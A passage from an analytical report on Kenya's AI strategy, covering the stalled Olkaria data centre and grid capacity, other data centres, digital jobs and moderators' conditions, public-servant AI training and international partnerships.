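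Ruto was right about the full site, although "half the country" overstates its share of record peak demand, which would be 41%. Adding 1,000 MW to that peak gives 3,444 MW, more than all of Kenya's grid-connected power stations could produce at full output. The stations never all run at full output, because solar panels stop at night and rivers run low. Kimani gives a higher peak of over 3,000 MW in 2025, which would make the shortage worse but is hard to reconcile with Ruto's figure of 2,300 MW that November.

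The first phase was a much smaller problem. It would have raised the record peak to 2,544 MW, well within installed capacity. But Kenya already cuts power in the evenings, so another 100 MW of demand day and night would have had a noticeable effect. KenGen says some transmission lines also carry over 120% of their intended load. Building next to the geothermal wells at Olkaria would not have solved this, because homes and businesses already use that electricity and KenGen would have had to generate more.

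The 2024 plans did not require 1,000 MW at the start. The companies may later have asked for a bigger first phase, which would be consistent with Tanui's remark about "the scale of the data centre they wanted".

Tanui gives a figure of 150 MW for 2028, but another of his slides lists more than 160 MW announced in the past year alone. If either total includes Olkaria's first 100 MW, most of the expected growth depends on a stalled project.

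### What has happened since May 2026

As of early December 2026, there are no known reports of a new agreement or of construction at Olkaria. In September Microsoft appointed Angela Nganga, a specialist in government relations, to lead its business in East Africa. *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) described Olkaria as Microsoft's "most stalled African project". The company has kept spending elsewhere on the continent, and in April it announced a $329 million expansion of its cloud services in South Africa, which has the Azure region nearest to Kenya.

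On 12 October Microsoft told staff at its Africa Development Centre in Nairobi that the centre would shut, according to a CIO Africa report quoted in *Microsoft’s Africa Development Centre in Nairobi is inexplicably closing down* (Thome, 2026). A Capital FM report, republished as allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), says Microsoft is closing only part of it. The centre is an engineering office, not a data centre. It opened in 2019 and by 2022 had more than 450 full-time employees, working in areas including software, machine learning and data science.

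Microsoft called the closure a proposed change within a global reorganisation and said it remained committed to Kenya. That is believable, since two weeks later it offered voluntary severance to some 60,000 people, over a quarter of its staff, to save money as its AI bill rose (TechCentral, *Microsoft offers voluntary severance to 60 000 staff as AI bill mounts*, 2026). These reports do not connect the closure with Olkaria. The closure is still a loss for a strategy that depends on skilled engineers having good jobs in Kenya.

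Amaco, a Greek energy group, has since proposed a $1.5 billion AI data centre in Mombasa that would run entirely on its own power supply, according to *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa* (Whitehead, 2026). The project would avoid the shortage Ruto described, but it would help meet the strategy's energy target only if its power came from renewable sources.

### Konza, Oracle and smaller data centres

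The state already has a data centre at Konza Technopolis. Huawei, Tanui's former employer, built it with a Chinese loan that Kenya agreed in 2019, while he was running the Konza authority. A public body controls the site, so it is closer to the drafters' idea of data sovereignty than an Azure region would be, but its equipment and financing came from abroad.

Tanui has recently been enthusiastic about Oracle, the American software company, which is bringing its cloud platform to Nairobi. "One of the world's most advanced AI platforms is finally coming to Kenya," he said at an Oracle summit in the city, as Otieno reports in *Ministry urges public sector to adopt AI, Cloud Computing*. He attributed Oracle's decision to the government's long engagement with global technology firms, and said the platform would serve innovators, businesses and public institutions. His minister, William Kabogo,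 was more cautious at the same event, saying public bodies would have to classify their data first and buy only from accredited providers.

Oracle is renting space from iXAfrica rather than building a giant campus. iXAfrica's Nairobi data centre opened in early 2025 with 4.5 MW of power for computers, and a further 18 MW is planned. Tech-ish argues that the grid can absorb sites of 4 to 20 MW without trouble, and the evidence so far supports this. The arrangement gives Kenyan organisations local computing power but only part of what data sovereignty requires. Their data would be stored in Kenya, but American law can compel American companies such as Oracle to hand over data they store abroad.

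Nxtra, a subsidiary of the telecoms group Airtel Africa, began building a 44 MW data centre at Tatu City, outside Nairobi, in September 2025 and aimed to finish in 2026. In September 2026 the American company Digital Realty opened its NBO2 data centre in Nairobi. At the launch, Tanui promised further work on policy to make Kenya "an attractive investment destination", quoted in allAfrica's *East Africa* (2026). Technology companies have also launched a "sovereign cloud" for sensitive data, which Njaaga's *Tech firms launch country first sovereign cloud to protect sensitive data* describes as Kenya's first.

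Experts quoted in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026) favour smaller sites across Africa. This seems right for Kenya, at least until the grid grows. Three medium-sized data centres could meet the strategy's target without a guarantee on the scale Microsoft wanted, and the failure of one would matter less.

### Land, water and local benefit around Olkaria

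Okoth, a Kenyan labour and tax activist, gives the fullest criticism of the Olkaria project in *From blooms to bytes*. Okoth compares the project with the flower farms that spread around Naivasha from the late 1980s, which brought thousands of jobs along with disputes over working conditions, pollution and tax. Okoth writes as if construction of the data centre had already begun, which it had not when Semafor looked into it, but the article's questions would apply to any large site there.

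Water is the most pressing concern. Many data centres cool their servers by evaporating fresh water, and Olkaria is in a dry area where farmers and flower growers already compete for it. Before the project stalled, Microsoft had partly addressed this in *Accelerating AI opportunity and climate solutions in Africa* (2024), which described a design with "state-of-the-art water conservation technology" that would run entirely on geothermal power. This promise concerns equipment and doesn't establish how much water the site would take from the basin.

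Okoth also asks whether the companies would pay normal land rates and rents for their plot in KenGen's 342-hectare industrial park. G42 might be able to use a treaty between Kenya and the United Arab Emirates to shield profits from Kenya's 30% corporate tax, and heavy use of contractors could reduce payroll contributions.

Kenya Power, the national distributor, would miss out on a very large customer if the data centre bought power directly from KenGen. Kenya Power uses income from big industrial users to keep prices down for homes and rural areas, so Okoth fears that households would pay more. A new site wouldn't reduce Kenya Power's current income, so the risk is greater if existing industrial customers also start buying directly.

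## Skills, public services and international partnerships

Tanui expects young Kenyans to benefit from digital technology, including AI, mostly through paid work. He says in The Standard's *Job creation* that creating digital jobs is one of the best ways to deal with unemployment. In ITWeb Africa's *Kenya places youths at the core of digital economy*, his examples of digital jobs are freelancing, e-commerce, the creative industries and business process outsourcing, in which companies pay outside firms for work such as customer support or data labelling.

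He has also launched the Digital Outsourcing Jobs for Kenya's Youth programme. It builds on Ajira Digital, which prepares people for online work, and Jitume, a network of public digital hubs. Education News' *New outsourcing initiative positions Kenya as global IT hub, creates youth employment* reports that at the launch he asked companies for more mentoring, internships and job placements. According to a press release from his ministry, he called for AI in vocational courses and for employers to help write the curriculum when he spoke at a technical college in the Rift Valley in October 2026.

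### Two million trained, 300,000 online jobs

The headline figures come from President Ruto, not Tanui. *Kenya digital push trains 2 million youth, creates 300,000 online jobs* (Kihaki, 2025) reports Ruto's claim to Parliament that the government had trained nearly two million young people in digital skills over three years and created 300,000 online jobs. That is roughly one job for every six people trained, but the totals don't show whether the jobs went to people who took the training.

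Citizen Digital's *Ruto urges youth to seize digital, housing and labour mobility opportunities* quotes a higher figure from Ruto of 330,000 young people "working and monetising their talent online". That description could cover either a full-time job or a single payment for a logo. No breakdown by earnings or hours can be found, nor can any independent check of the totals.

*Government Making Deliberate Investments to Create Jobs*, published by Kenya's presidency, lists 316 finished hubs and 404 under way. Together they would cover about half of the 1,450 wards where Ruto wants one.

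According to allAfrica, Tanui told a National Assembly committee in November 2026 that most of the best-equipped hubs, called Centres of Excellence, were more than 75% complete, and that he expected them to be fully equipped by January. The government was replacing contractors at fewer than five stalled sites. It had 8,000 devices in stock, another 10,000 in transit and 20,000 in the final stage of procurement.

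Under his plan, each Centre of Excellence would get 100 devices and each standard hub 20 to 30. A standard hub in every ward would need 29,000 to 43,500 devices in total. The 38,000 he listed might barely be enough, but fewer than a quarter had arrived.

The hubs matter because many young people with phones are not online. Tanui's 2026 World Bank slides show that over 80% of Kenyans aged 18 to 34 own a mobile phone, but only 58.6% use the internet.

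Schools are at an earlier stage. In June 2026 Tanui discussed digital literacy with John Ololtuaa, the new PS for Basic Education. Kibugi (2026), in *PS Tanui, Ololtuaa discuss digital learning in schools*, quotes Tanui's hope that every learner, "regardless of location or background", will have the tools and skills to thrive. Kibugi mentions no programme, budget or date.

### What digital work pays, and what it costs

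The Kenyan government plans to create a million jobs, but independent researchers have focused more on the quality of these jobs than on their number. Fairwork, a project at the Oxford Internet Institute that studies working conditions in the digital economy, is sceptical of the plan. Its *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025) reports that workers in outsourcing centres earn barely more than the minimum wage after allowing for unpaid overtime and corrections. Content moderators, who review violent and abusive posts, also face a high risk of secondary trauma.

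Some moderators in Kenya reportedly earned $1.46 to $3.74 an hour, while similar work in the United States paid $21 to $27, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya sets standards for AI workers*. In a survey linked to KICTANet, 27% of moderators reported significant mental distress.

The work can also disappear quickly. In April 2026 the outsourcing company Sama announced it would lay off 1,108 staff in Nairobi after losing its contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

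Sama and Meta had been in court over working conditions since May 2022, when Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, sued them. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that Sama took the problem to the President. Fairwork (2025) warned that a business law bill then before Parliament could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour and human rights violations. The courts have been more helpful to the workers. The Court of Appeal rejected Meta's argument that the workers could not sue it in Kenya.

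The ministry's draft AI policy would do more for these workers than most of Kenya's existing plans. It proposes written contracts, access to mental health care, limits on prolonged exposure to disturbing material, and proportionate workplace monitoring. Its duties would also apply to the foreign companies that commission the work. Mwanaspoti's *AI giants face new minimum pay, mental healthcare rule in Kenya* quotes the draft as acknowledging that these workers face "unique occupational risks".

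The proposal to benchmark pay against international rates is harder to get right. Companies send this work to Kenya partly because wages are low, so a benchmark close to American pay could lead them to move it elsewhere. Contracts and counselling cost much less and would deal with some of the worst complaints.

Tanui does not appear to have commented publicly on content moderators' pay or trauma. At the jobs programme's launch, he said responsible outsourcing needed governance and trust, and in 2023 he complained that Africa was stuck with labelling data. His published comments on the draft policy are about AI in general.

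Tanui has said little in public about the jobs AI may eliminate, although the strategy lists job losses as a risk. By contrast, allAfrica reports that Thigo, the President's technology envoy, said in August 2026 that "the reality is jobs will be lost" and that he expected workers who don't combine their job with AI to be displaced.

The online work Tanui recommends is unusually exposed to automation, which is a serious problem for his approach. AI models can already do much of the writing, transcription, customer support and simple coding that foreign clients buy from freelancers. Training people to use AI in this work will help some of them, but clients may need fewer freelancers when each one gets more done.

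The strategy depends on skilled people staying in Kenya, yet Ruto presents the 540,000 Kenyans who found jobs abroad in three years as a success. Few of them are likely to be AI engineers, though. Online work also lets people earn foreign wages without leaving, as Thigo argues.

### Training public servants

The largest AI training scheme is for government staff. The Africa Centre of Competence for Digital and AI Skilling, also called the Regional Centre of Competence, is a joint project of Tanui's ministry, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and Microsoft. The Kenya School of Government hosts it in Nairobi. Tanui said the centre would "accelerate the continent's transformation agenda", according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya opens Africa's first AI skilling centre* (2024).

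The partners launched the centre in December 2024 to train 100,000 government workers, according to VOA's *UN digital program seeks to empower Africa's public workers* (2024). Kenya School of Government's *The Regional Centre of Competence* gives a three-year period for this, or about 33,000 people a year. It is unclear how many of them are meant to be Kenyan. UNDP's *Africa Centre of Competence for Digital and Artificial Intelligence Skilling* describes a first cohort from seven countries, including Uganda, Rwanda and Nigeria.

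Progress was slow at first. Officials and experts met to validate the curriculum in July 2025, and Tanui co-chaired the first project board meeting in August (Kanali, *Kenya unveils AI skilling project for 100,000 public servants*, 2025). In November, nearly a year after the launch, the centre was inviting officers in roughly the middle grades of the civil service to enrol (TechAfrica News, *Kenya Launches Digital and AI Skilling Program for Public Servants*, 2025).

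The curriculum has four levels, from basic skills to leadership, and covers AI tools, their ethical use and data governance. UNDP's *Kenya Validates Training Blueprint For Its Public Service* (2025) says the centre still needs more money, staff and technical help. No figure can be found for how many people the centre has trained.

Senior officials can also take an online course on AI in government from UNESCO and the University of Oxford. Tanui said it "fosters visionary and ethical leadership". The Joint SDG Fund, the UN fund behind the programme, wants to train over 20,000 Kenyan public servants by 2027. By March 2026, civil servants were beginning to apply what they had learned, according to the fund's *Kenya Accelerates Governance-Led AI Transformation* (2026). The fund is judging its own programme, so an outside evaluation would be more convincing.

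Huawei agreed in May 2026 to support training and certification for another 2,000 people in government, according to The Star's *KSG, Huawei seal deal to train public servants in AI, cybersecurity* (2026). Otieno reports that Kabogo has said the ministry is working with Oracle on courses for universities and digital hubs.

Microsoft, Huawei and Oracle help to train people who may later choose between their products or regulate the companies. This is a clear conflict of interest, although there is no evidence that the courses favour any supplier. The Kenya School of Government could reduce the conflict by having its own staff or a university write the lessons on procurement.

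### Online services and AI services

According to Tanui's slides, Kenya has digitised over 22,000 public services, and eCitizen, the government's online services portal, has over 14.5 million account holders. He repeated both figures in May 2026 at AI Everything GITEX Kenya, an international technology conference in Nairobi, according to Dawan Africa (2026).

These impressive numbers do not measure the use of AI. When someone renews a licence online, ordinary software can collect the form, take the payment and update a database. The service would use AI if it answered a spoken question, read a scanned document or flagged applications that looked fraudulent.

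Tanui's slides don't give the number of services that do any of this, and he named no working example in his reported remarks at the conference. The slides mostly cover AI use by companies and individuals. Half of Kenya's banks have adopted it, telecoms companies use it heavily, and 42% of Kenyan internet users use ChatGPT. By mid-2026, 97.5% of Kenyan respondents to an international survey had used an AI tool in the previous month.

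Many Kenyans therefore already use AI, mainly through foreign companies' products and without much help from the strategy. Thigo warns against celebrating high use for its own sake. In allAfrica's report of his August interview, he says Kenyans risk "outsourcing our lives and our brains to these machines".

Tanui's November evidence to MPs also concerned digital access rather than AI. Parliament wants information centres in the digital hubs, where people could watch debates and read bills and committee reports. Tanui recommended putting them in the Centres of Excellence, which have room for broadcasting terminals, interactive boards and video conferencing, and said the plan would need no extra construction. The information centres could be useful to people without a good connection at home.

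Parliament is also seeking an AI-powered portal to process public submissions on bills, though this is still only a plan. The software could sort thousands of comments quickly, but clerks would need to check that it hadn't left out unusual objections in favour of popular ones.

Digitisation helps prepare for AI by creating records that a system could later use, but the government still has to decide who may use them and for what. At the May conference, Tanui called the data governance framework "a key foundation for AI". The ministry has published a draft data governance policy, which CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* treats as part of the same legal structure as the draft AI policy.

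### Kenya and the African Union's strategy

Kenya was the 16th African country to have a national AI strategy, according to CIPIT's *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030*. Mauritius, Egypt and Rwanda were among those that had one earlier. The African Union had launched its Continental AI Strategy in 2024.

CIPIT finds the Kenyan and AU strategies closely aligned. Both promote the use of AI in areas such as health, farming and education, and both call for better infrastructure, skills, datasets and research, along with ethical safeguards. The similarity is to be expected, since most African governments face the same shortages.

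Kenya's strategy aims to make the country a regional leader in AI and a net exporter of AI technology and services. But in Tanui's slides, Kenya ranks eighth in Africa for government AI readiness and fourth for AI talent, behind South Africa, Tunisia and Egypt.

If each country tries to become the continent's hub, they may duplicate expensive work that they could share. Languages spoken in several countries, such as Swahili, are an obvious area to work on together. The draft AI policy may also need more on cooperation, since Kambua writes that CIPESA asked the ministry to align it more closely with regional and international frameworks.

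### The voice AI partnership with India and Italy

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Kenya joined India and Italy in a partnership to spread voice-based AI in Africa. Kenya's Ministry of ICT's *India, Italy, and Kenya Partner to Drive Sovereign AI Adoption Across Africa* (2026) names three joint leaders:

- EkStep Foundation, an Indian non-profit;
- the Kenyan ministry's directorate for the digital economy and emerging technologies;
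- Italy's industry ministry, through the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which it runs with UNDP.

Mary Kerema, the ministry's ICT secretary, signed a letter of strategic intent on Kenya's behalf, and Kabogo witnessed it. The ministry's statement does not mention Tanui, and no comment by him on the partnership can be found.

The partners want to build tools for farming, health, education, livelihoods and public services that work in local languages and over poor connections. A farmer might ring a number and describe a sick cow in Kalenjin. One model would turn her speech into text, another would find or write an answer, and a third would read it aloud to her. She would not need to read, type or own a smartphone. By Tanui's figures, 44% of mobile devices in Kenya are basic feature phones.

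Shared voice models and cheaper computing power should keep down the cost of each tool. The partnership is part of an effort to create 100 "AI diffusion pathways" by 2030, which seems to mean tested ways of taking AI projects from pilot to wide use. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Africa at the AI Table* a target of 15 real-world applications by the end of 2026.

With less than a month left, it is unclear how many of the 15 exist. Neither Ngugi nor the ministry named any in February. The ministry did say that a forum in Nairobi had given African developers immediate access to computing resources, but the forum took place before the agreement.

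The partnership looks better suited to the strategy than a large data centre, because it starts with local languages and cheap phones. Its weakness is that the ministry lists data ownership as a priority but doesn't say who will own the voice recordings or the models trained on them. Kenya could help build a Kalenjin speech model and still need a foreign partner's permission to change it.

### Tanui, Kabogo and Thigo

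Kenya has no single spokesman on AI abroad. Kabogo went as minister to New Delhi and to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He tends to talk about national ambition, and at the strategy's launch he said Kenya would be "active architects of our digital future", according to Kenya News Agency's *CS Kabogo Unveils AI Strategy 2025-2030 to Lead Kenya’s Digital Revolution*.

Tanui usually talks about what the government has built. His international speeches are largely about cables, online services and openness to investors, though he also called for ethical principles in Seoul and security measures in Barcelona. At the May conference he said Kenya had "laid the necessary infrastructure" to become a leading technology hub.

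This was too generous, because the country's data centres were still under 20 MW. He also said Kenya had laid eight undersea cables, but according to a note on his slides, that figure includes planned cables.

Thigo reports to the President rather than to the ministry, and he is freer to discuss what could go wrong. He has named job losses, loss of human agency, harm to children and exclusion as the main risks. His office also works on investment. In early 2026 it described talks with the trade minister about helping start-ups grow and raising more money for them within Kenya (Office of the Special Envoy on Technology, 2026).

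Thigo and Tanui differ most clearly on foreign investment. Tanui says in his slides that over 80% of venture capital for Kenyan start-ups comes from international investors, and presents this as a sign of "strong international confidence". Thigo calls the reliance on external investment a risk. Both have a point, because foreign investors choose Kenya over other countries but can also withdraw at the same time when interest rates rise or investment trends change.

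### Foreign help and self-sufficiency

Kenya can't reach the strategy's goals without foreign partners, at least for now, but what the country keeps when a partnership ends is more important.

Tech Policy Press' *How Digital Colonialism Threatens Kenya's Silicon Savannah* gives a discouraging example. Kenyan doctors use a database to develop AI tools that predict antibiotic resistance. Local institutions helped to create this technology and can use it, but the drug company Pfizer owns the database and the intellectual property.

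It is hard to tell how common such terms are. Atieno and colleagues counted at least 12 publicly documented dealings between Kenya and large technology companies since 2023, and found that the agreements and negotiations behind many of them remained hidden. Ngugi argues that Kenya should trade access to its data and markets for local ownership and real transfers of knowledge. Voters can't judge whether Kenya has made that trade without seeing the contracts.

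Research capacity is probably the best protection against dependence. In May 2026 Tanui announced that the Kenya Advanced Institute of Science and Technology had received its charter the week before, and said it would be "driving our research". The institute is modelled on South Korea's KAIST, so it too began with a foreign idea, but its graduates and discoveries could strengthen Kenya's position in later deals.

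Thigo's proposal for shared computing infrastructure would also help. A small company that makes tools for farmers can't afford its own data centre, and its customers can't pay enough to cover one. If several industries and universities shared the cost, more of the work could stay in Kenya.
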